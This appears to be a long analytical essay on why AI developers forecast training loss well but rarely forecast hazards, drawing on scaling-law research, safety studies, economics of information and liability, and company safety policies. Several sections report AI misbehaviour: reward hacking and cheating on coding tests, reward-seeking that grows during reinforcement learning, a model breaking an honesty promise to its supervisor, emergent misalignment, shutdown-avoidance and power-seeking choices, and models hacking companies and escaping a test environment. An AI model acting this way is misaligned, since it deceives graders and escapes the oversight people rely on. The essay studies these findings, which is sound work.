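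Developers do think about failures in advance. The system card OpenAI published with the GPT-4 report described risks the company foresaw, including disinformation, cyberattacks and the proliferation of weapons. Describing them saved no compute, so savings cannot be the only reason developers consider what might go wrong. But OpenAI published the card after the model was finished and outside experts had tried to make it misbehave.

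Adoption of these methods therefore shows only that developers accept forecasts they can check on small models, which is less than the argument needs. They may still distrust warnings about failures that no model has shown, and that distrust would be a reason other than profit for neglecting some hazards. It would not justify neglecting all of them, because a developer who trusts a fitted curve for programming problems has no principled reason to reject one for a dangerous skill that small models already partly have.

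### Feedback, measurement and repetition

Large compute savings do not require much prior prediction. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of published model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs by a factor of 3.7. The advantage of better text may be smaller for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. Still, according to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, researchers can find many of these improvements just by training models on different data and comparing the results. Developers seem to adopt whatever they can test easily, with or without a theory or a scaling law.

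Loss forecasts are unusually easy to test. A learning rate that is far too high can make the loss rise sharply within hours, and developers can check a forecast of the final loss when the run ends, at most a few months later. If they forecast that a model will help someone build a weapon, they may not know for years whether they were right.

People also agree on what loss is and how to calculate it. OpenAI chose to forecast loss partly because it tends to be less noisy than other measures. Patel and Han could not use loss because their models were trained on different kinds of text, so they averaged ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. This made their results noisier, so they had to repeat runs with different random starting points. Hazards are even harder to measure, since experts can disagree about how much help to a novice would count as dangerous.

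Finally, developers can repeat small training runs hundreds of times, as Porian and colleagues did, and the size of run they can repeat keeps growing. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, so a run of that size could serve as an experiment. Nobody can repeat a serious accident to improve a forecast of it, although developers can repeat a test for a dangerous ability on many small models.

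These features of loss forecasts favour the epistemic explanation. If developers adopt the predictions that they can check quickly against an agreed number, they will neglect most hazards even when they would gain from foreseeing them. The poor forecasts of commercially useful abilities fit this pattern. But loss is easy to measure partly by luck, because the training software calculates it at every step anyway. For a hazard, someone has to pay biologists or security experts to write the test and agree on what score would be dangerous. Hazards therefore lack an agreed number partly because of how much developers have chosen to spend on producing one.

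## How well hazards have been predicted

Researchers have nonetheless made numerical forecasts about a few hazards, and some came true, which is evidence against the epistemic explanation. Other hazards surprised nearly everyone, including academics with no product to protect, which supports that explanation.

### Training against a flawed judge

Overoptimisation is the hazard with the best formulas for predicting it. It happens when training pushes a model too hard towards an imperfect measure of quality. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The chatbot's answers improve at first, but later it begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the predicted score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

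Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Fitting curves takes many human judgments, which are expensive, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to measure how good the chatbot's answers really were.

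They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the trained chatbot's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. A divergence of 6 means that the answers have typically become about 400 times more probable. KL grows roughly as the square of a distance, so the formulas use its square root, d. If the chatbot writes n answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest (best-of-n), the gold score changes by

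R(d) = d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it changes by

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β how quickly exploitation undoes it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the best-of-n score peaks at 1.00 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers per question. The gain falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula fitted the new results well. Both of the formula's constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so a developer could use small reward models to estimate how far it can safely optimise against a larger one. However, they found no satisfactory formula for the smaller model's own score, which is the number a developer sees during training.

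Other researchers have extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods with half the error of a quadratic curve when GPT-4 judged the answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of data. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, performance grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Doubling the divergence at which performance stops growing therefore requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. This law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

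The main weakness of this work is that each study uses another network as the judge, and humans may be fooled by different outputs. Still, these are real forecasts of a model getting worse in a way its developer did not intend. Customers also notice this failure, because an overoptimised chatbot gives bad answers.

### Rare failures among billions of queries

Misuse is harder to predict because a company might test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. If none of 3,000 test answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence). At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce a million harmful answers daily.

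Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a way to get more information from each test query in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model may refuse a query on one attempt and comply on another. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. If the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000, the elicitation probability is 0.0001, and a single test would almost certainly produce a refusal and make the query look harmless.

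Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, which are too rare to appear in a small test. Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the highest values in a large sample are usually distributed. Engineers use it to estimate the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of records. The method has four steps.

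1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each one to the score −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to queries that are rarer than any in the test.

The straight line is equivalent to the power law −ln p(n) = kn^−c, where p(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds. In the table's invented example, the first two rows come from the test and the rest are calculated from the power law.

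| One query in | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 |

None of the 1,000 test queries has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, but the forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries will include one that does so about once in 60 attempts. Many queries that rarely work can also together make a harmful answer likely. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

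For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests they measured the probability that a query would elicit one particular harmful answer, because the network can compute this in a single pass. They used an extreme-value method to forecast, from small samples of the queries, the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes, the average miss was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, missed by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

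They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The model answered multiple-choice questions under different instructions of the kind a business might give it before users arrive. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller, 0.14 against 0.18, on questions where the model had never favoured the bad option during testing, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

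These results are good evidence that some misuse is predictable, but the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their methods when one fails. The forecasts also need a finished model, so they come too late to affect what the developer trains.

### Dangerous abilities by date

A forecast of what future models will be able to do gives more warning. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted the scores of the best AI agents about a year ahead. They fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that rating to a benchmark score. They used release date instead of training compute because companies no longer disclose compute for most leading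 models. In backtests on 38 older models, this method's predictions for the leading models were off by about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.9 points for a curve fitted directly to compute.

They then tested 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions. They forecast that in January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and a simple agent would score 54%. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and a deliberately basic agent using the same model scored about 74%. The forecast was about 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for simple ones. Their best guess was that a model would reach 90% in March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview that April.

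The forecast for hacking was less accurate. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 66% on Cybench by January 2026, but Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored about 82%. They had warned that their figures might be too low because the forecast did not account for models that reason at length before answering. They also noted that people had put far less effort into improving results on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, so there was less data on hacking. This gap exists partly because high bug-fixing scores help developers sell models.

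The forecast for RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, was that agents would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval of almost eight years is too wide to be much use for planning safeguards. Forecasts by date also describe the industry's best model, so unless a company keeps up with the leader, it can't use them to predict whether its own next model will be dangerous.

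### Surprises

The strongest evidence for the epistemic explanation comes from cases where people were looking for changes and still failed to predict them. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022), from Anthropic, collects such cases. In its best-known example, three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The smooth fall in loss gave no indication of this jump. A dangerous skill could appear in the same way.

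Part of the jump comes from the scoring, which counted a sum as correct only if every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 43% of the time gets 8% of the sums right, and at 93% per digit it gets 80% right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly look gradual under a finer measure. Such a measure might have given some warning here, but only to someone who already suspected that addition was worth testing.

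Trends can also change direction. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, gave awards to eleven tasks on which larger models do worse. Such a task looks like a hazard that grows with scale. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then reported tests of models trained with five times as much compute as those in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four of the eleven tasks. It fell and then recovered on six, and it improved on the last. One of the prizewinning tasks was Hindsight Neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 reversed the earlier decline. Extrapolating the original trends to only five times the compute would have given the wrong direction on most of the tasks, while OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss held over a factor of 10,000 in compute. These errors would have been false alarms, but a trend that looks reassuring can reverse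 just as easily.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), written mostly by academics and independent researchers, reports the surprise that is hardest to attribute to incentives. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave misaligned answers on subjects unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class.

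Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence than asking afterwards, when many people would say they had expected the results. But being surprised is a weaker failure than testing a forecasting method and getting the wrong answer, and nobody had a method for forecasting these results.

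Researchers know about the effect but still cannot easily predict it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the later experiments. Anthropic found strong, consistent misalignment after a model learned to cheat in its own coding environments. When Britain's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models, the models learned to cheat just as reliably, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent.

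### Habits that spread during reinforcement learning

Researchers are now trying to predict such side effects of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models learn to seek high grades from the grader, the automated process that scores their work during reinforcement learning. A model that aims to do the task and a model that aims for a high grade behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To tell them apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. If the copies then behave differently, the model is acting on its beliefs about the grader. Stating what the grader rewards in the prompt works less well, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer the testers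 seem to want.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish a task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

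Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase in future models because companies are using far more reinforcement learning, models are getting better at noticing how people train them, and ordinary safety training may fail to remove a habit that earns high reward. They don't predict how large the increase will be or when it will happen. The prediction may also not apply to every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. However, this was one person's course project, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the habit to develop.

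A quantitative theory would predict when it does develop. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for how training changes any trait of a model's answers, whether or not the reward depends on it. It turned out to be the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 if an answer shows the trait and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

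ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of these 10% more probable (ω = 1.1). Probabilities must add up to one, so the other answers become 2.5% less probable (ω = 0.975). The covariance is 0.02, and flattery rises from 20% to 22%. If flattering answers also tend to be correct, this can happen at every step even though nobody rewards flattery.

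Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from the user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was usually wrong in some runs and usually right in others. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely tracked this change.

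It did so only after the fact, because calculating ω requires the model produced by the training step. A forecast would have to estimate the covariance beforehand, perhaps from how often the trait appears in highly rewarded answers. In a small simulation by the same researchers, traits that correlated positively with reward spread, and traits that correlated negatively with it faded. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread. OpenAI's programming forecasts had a similar limit, since small models had to have some of the skill already.

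Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can measure each one. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in only one of 100 training environments is reinforced only there, while asking what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 100. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it becomes dominant, and the relationship is roughly a power law.

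If that law held for real models, a developer could estimate before a run whether its mix of tasks would produce a reward-seeker. Nobody has shown this yet, so the state of the theory supports the epistemic explanation. That support is weaker than it looks, because the Price equation is over fifty years old and the sycophancy test used a small model that almost any laboratory could train. Neither the mathematics nor the compute required explains why this work appeared only in 2026.

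### Why hazards are harder to measure than loss

A hazard, unlike loss, can usually be measured in several ways, and an obvious measure can track the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and finds that many of the scores rise with general ability and training compute. A developer could forecast such a score well from compute but learn little except that the next model will be more capable. That is useful for some hazards, because knowledge that helps attackers does grow with ability. But if a benchmark is meant to measure honesty, a forecast that mostly reflects the model's size may be falsely reassuring. A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good either, because a meaningless score would also have a low correlation.

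A hazard also depends on what happens to the model after pretraining. The developer can train the same base model to refuse dangerous requests or to answer them. Users then add their own software. In the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent, while the best public agent built on it fixed 62.2%. A forecast based on the simple agent would have predicted only about half the fix rate that people achieved with the model.

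Harm also depends on what users intend. A model that finds security flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them, and its score is the same whoever uses it. To predict harm, a developer would need to know how many users want to cause it, how skilled they are and what other obstacles they face, and neither the training data nor the loss curve contains this information.

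The greatest practical difference between predicting loss and predicting hazards is how hard it is to check the prediction. Developers can measure loss on every training batch, but measuring whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology took a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes that trial, which had 153 participants. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed a core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

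So few people finished that only a very large effect could have shown up in the main result. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 700 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. A trial of that size would still give only one point on a curve, and a scaling law needs several, from models of different sizes. The smallest models would probably not help novices at all, so their points would be useless. Trials are also slow. The novices worked with models from mid-2025, and companies had released better ones by the time the results came out in February 2026.

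Money is less of an obstacle than time. At a guessed $50,000 per participant, a trial with 700 participants would cost $35 million, close to the $32 million that a settings search like GPT-3's would cost for a run the size of Grok 4's. Developers could also run cheaper written tests often and use an occasional trial to check what the written scores mean.

### Hazards that also spoil the product

Several of the successful predictions concern failures that a company would want to prevent even if it cared only about sales. Overoptimisation and following a user's wrong hint both make a chatbot worse at its job. Reward-seeking fits only partly, because customers will complain about a coding agent that cheats on its tests but may never notice one that behaves well only when it expects a grader to check.

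Misuse differs from hazards that hurt sales, because someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model has received what they asked for, and ordinary customers are unaffected. The work by Jones and colleagues came mainly from a company, which shows that developers do not study only hazards that hurt sales, and its forecasts are among the most accurate. In that work, as in the work by Gao and colleagues, a computer could easily score every answer. The accuracy of the forecasts seems more closely related to how easy the outcomes are to measure than to the commercial value of predicting them, which favours the epistemic explanation.

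The evidence on how well hazards have been predicted covers only the hazards that somebody has tried to forecast. None of the successful forecasts came from a developer using its small models to predict a dangerous ability before training a large one. This is despite the fact that a computer can check the answers to Cybench tasks, as it can for the programming problems in OpenAI's forecast.

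## What a developer gains from knowing a hazard

A developer that could forecast a dangerous ability from its small models may still gain little from doing so. Economists call such a gain the value of information, meaning how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Information that would not change the choice has no value in this sense, even if the subject is serious.

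### A worked example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its next model will have an ability that leads to $10 billion of harm. Safeguards costing $50 million would prevent the harm completely. With a perfect forecast, the developer would know whether the model will have the ability before deciding on the safeguards.

If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it will install the safeguards even without a forecast, because they cost $50 million and the expected harm is $500 million. With the forecast, it installs them only in the 5% of cases where it needs them, at an average cost of $2.5 million. The forecast therefore saves the developer an average of $47.5 million, but it prevents no harm, since the developer would have installed the safeguards anyway.

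Suppose the developer bears only 2% of the harm, or $200 million, and other people bear the rest. Its expected loss is $10 million, less than the $50 million cost of the safeguards, so without a forecast it skips them. With a forecast, it pays $50 million instead of $200 million whenever the hazard is real. Its average cost falls from $10 million to $2.5 million, which makes the forecast worth $7.5 million to the developer. The expected cost to everyone, including the developer, falls from $500 million to $2.5 million. The developer receives about 1.5% of that gain.

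A developer that bears 0.4% of the harm would lose $40 million if the hazard were real. It would not spend $50 million to prevent that loss even if it were certain of the hazard, so the forecast is worth nothing to it. The forecast could still be useful to a government or customer that can act on it.

In general, let p be the chance of the hazard, H the harm, f the share the developer bears and S the cost of the safeguards. The value of a perfect forecast is

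V = min(S, pfH) − p × min(S, fH)

The first term is the expected cost of the best choice without a forecast, and the second is the expected cost with one. In this example, V is zero until the developer's share of the harm reaches 0.5%, then rises linearly to $47.5 million at a share of 10% and stays there. A biology trial with 700 novices would cost $35 million, by the rough guess in the previous section. If the forecast required such a trial, a developer bearing 10% of the harm would pay for it, while one bearing 2% would do so only if it could reuse the results for several models.

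### Forecasts that make mistakes

Suppose the forecast misses one hazard in ten but never raises a false alarm. A developer that bears all the harm and relies on this forecast buys safeguards 4.5% of the time, for an expected cost of $2.25 million. An unpredicted hazard occurs 0.5% of the time, which adds an expected cost of $50 million. The total of $52.25 million is more than the price of installing the safeguards every time, so the developer should ignore the forecast and always install them. With these numbers, a forecast has to catch more than about 90.5% of hazards to save this developer money.

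The same forecast is worth $6.75 million to a developer that bears 2% of the harm, nearly as much as a perfect forecast would be. Without a forecast, this developer would have no safeguards, so catching nine hazards in ten is a large improvement. False alarms are a bigger problem for it, because they make it pay for safeguards it would normally skip.

| Share of harm borne | Choice without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast | Value if it misses 1 hazard in 10 | Value if it raises a false alarm for 1 safe model in 10 |
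|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Install safeguards | $47.5 million | 0 | $42.75 million |
| 2% | Skip safeguards | $7.5 million | $6.75 million | $2.75 million |
| 0.4% | Skip safeguards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Ignorance should lead to caution

The example suggests a way to test the two explanations. A developer that bears most of the harm and cannot predict it should take precautions with every model, so poor prediction alone should lead to more precaution. If a developer neither predicts a hazard nor guards against it, the more likely reasons are that it expects to bear little of the harm or sincerely believes the risk is small. With the figures above, a developer bearing all the harm would skip the safeguards only if it thought the chance of the hazard was below 0.5%, while one bearing 2% of it would skip them at any chance below 25%.

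An outsider who sees only that the safeguards are missing cannot tell which of these reasons applies, but what a company's leaders say about risk gives some indication. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), some researchers and industry leaders now think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. People who say this cannot easily claim they thought the risk was negligible, though they may still believe that the next model is safe.

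The test works only when precautions are cheap compared with the expected harm. Suppose a developer can prevent the harm only by holding the model back, which would cost $1 billion. Even if it bore all the harm, it would release the model, because the expected harm is $500 million. A perfect forecast would be worth $450 million to it, but if nobody can supply one, the developer will neither predict the hazard nor guard against it. Ignorance is enough to explain both failures. The test is therefore more useful for judging whether a company monitors its models than for judging whether it delays them.

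Several developers added extra safeguards against weapons development. This fits the epistemic explanation fairly well, since a cautious company should add safeguards against a danger it cannot rule out.

Developers' conduct in their own laboratories fits this account less well. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI said it had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test. Testers have a good reason to turn off refusals, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. That reason does not apply to monitoring, which could have continued without spoiling the test. OpenAI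 did have some monitoring, but it failed to flag what the models were doing.

### Liability and the wish to know

The law largely determines how much of the harm a developer pays for. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* gives two reasons why people who cause harm may pay too little: they may not have enough money, and their victims may never sue. A company with $10 billion of assets that causes $500 billion of harm can pay for at most 2% of it. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to find out whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

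Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied how legal rules affect the decision to learn about a danger. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise the results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If it can pay in full and has no insurance, it will learn as much about the risk, and take as much care, as is best for society. This is because a developer that bears all the harm gains exactly as much from a forecast as everyone together does, as the first row of the table shows.

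Under a negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the rule's effect on a company's incentive to gather information depends on details such as whether the company is liable for failing to inform itself or only for failing to take care. Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even make companies spend too much on information, because a company that meets the standard avoids all liability.

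Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can make ignorance attractive even when information is free. A firm might think its product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. With the right amount of care for each case, accidents and care together cost $100 million if the product is dangerous and $10 million if it is safe, an average of $55 million. Without knowing which, the firm chooses a middling amount of care at an average total cost of $58 million, which insurance can turn into a fixed sum. Finding out would save $3 million on average, but the firm would then face a cost of either $100 million or $10 million, so it will prefer not to know if it dislikes risk enough.

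This may matter little for a company whose shareholders invest in many firms. But insurance also protects the people in charge. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors had to pay with their own money.

They also stress that information has value only if it arrives before the decision it could change. The advantage of predicting a hazard over testing a finished model is that the information comes earlier.

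### Who pays for a method that everyone can use

The example so far assumes that a developer can buy a forecast. For most hazards, somebody first has to invent a forecasting method, and companies have a further reason to neglect that work. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that private firms spend too little on research because it is risky, the inventor can keep only part of the benefit, and others can reuse the results at little or no cost. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results are useful mainly for further research.

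Richard Nelson had made a similar case about basic science in 1959, and economists now often name the argument after Nelson and Arrow. Trajtenberg (2012), in *Can the Nelson-Arrow Paradigm Still Be the Beacon of Innovation Policy?*, describes its core as a wide gap between the return on research to society and the return to whoever paid for it.

A general method for predicting dangerous abilities would be basic research of this kind, because it would also make competitors' models safer and they would pay nothing for it. But rivals could also copy scaling laws and µP, and companies still paid for that work and even published it. A developer that pays for a scaling law gets a better model from its next run whatever its rivals do, whereas most of the benefit of a hazard forecast may go to strangers. The difficulty of owning knowledge therefore explains the neglect of hazards only in combination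 with the fact that developers bear a small share of the harm.

Trajtenberg also warns that nobody knows how large the shortfall in research is, and suggests looking for fields where the return to society is high and the private return is low. A forecast worth $497.5 million to everyone and $7.5 million to the developer would qualify, but these figures are invented. Real ones would require estimating risks that nobody can yet forecast.

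### Racing

Competition makes safeguards more expensive if they delay a release. Suppose the delay in the example also lets a rival take $300 million of business, which raises the full cost of the safeguards to $350 million. A developer that bears all the harm would still install them. A perfect forecast is now worth $332.5 million to that developer, because it would usually let the developer avoid an unnecessary delay. For a developer that bears 2% of the harm, the value of the forecast falls from $7.5 million to nothing, because the developer would accept a $200 million loss rather than spend $350 million to prevent it.

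Competition can encourage some kinds of research. Arrow calculated that an inventor gains more from selling a cost-saving process to a competitive industry than a monopolist gains from using the same process, because the monopolist was already making a profit before the invention. A race can therefore strengthen a developer's incentive to predict loss, which saves compute, while weakening its incentive to predict a hazard that might mean waiting.

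*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses a race of this kind. In its model, each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest team wins. The danger grows with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that learns a rival is close behind gains a reason to cut corners. The model treats the danger of cutting corners as already known, so it does not show that better hazard forecasts would make a race worse. But a forecast of what an AI model will be able to do is often both a hazard forecast and information about who is ahead.

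### Promises to forecast

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions before training. It made a similar commitment in December 2023 in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing catastrophic risks. It said it would forecast how risks develop to give itself time to prepare safety and security measures.

OpenAI does not appear to have published registered predictions of dangerous abilities for any later large model. It has continued to make forecasts, including projections for GPT-4.5.

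The second version of OpenAI's framework emphasizes detection. The passages quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describe tests meant to detect when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and must also have them during development if the model reaches "Critical". The requirement for safeguards during development is hard to meet without some kind of forecast, because a company that learns of a Critical ability from a test has already developed the model that has it.

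METR compared the policies of twelve companies and listed nine elements that many of them share. These include thresholds, tests and conditions for halting work, but not forecasting. Nine of the policies specify when the company will test its models, typically during training and before and after deployment. Eight include conditions for halting development.

The policies involve some thinking ahead. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. The company learns from this hazard analysis which abilities to look for, but not which model will have them. Anthropic came closer to forecasting in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which called for informal forecasts of whether further training would raise test results before the next round of tests. Such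 forecasts cover a few months and start from an existing model.

OpenAI stated the aim twice and seems to have done little in public to meet it, which fits the incentive explanation. The same record would also fit a company that tried, got poor results and saw no reason to publicize them. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing any attempts it made, including the failures.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

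In 2026 Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access to its internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The hazard is that AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can supervise. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

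According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

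When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report, Anthropic refused. White (2026) wrote to the committee's chair in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material is highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

The redactions show that a company can have a strong reason to withhold evidence about risk, and they suggest that it does collect such evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from METR's assessment that lists forecasts of a future model's metrics among the data that Anthropic shared. For a hazard like this one, a forecast of progress is also a forecast of risk. Hazard prediction may therefore look neglected partly because companies keep their predictions to themselves.

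Anthropic also gave METR a different account from the one it gave the public. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

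METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion had a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic could have fixed those faults with little effort and without telling competitors anything, so commercial secrecy does not excuse them.

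Anthropic had the right to veto or redact Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to remove. Still, the contrast with what Anthropic does redact fits Arrow's theory. Evidence that a model might misbehave is of limited use to a rival, while evidence of how AI speeds up research is useful to any company that wants to speed up its own.

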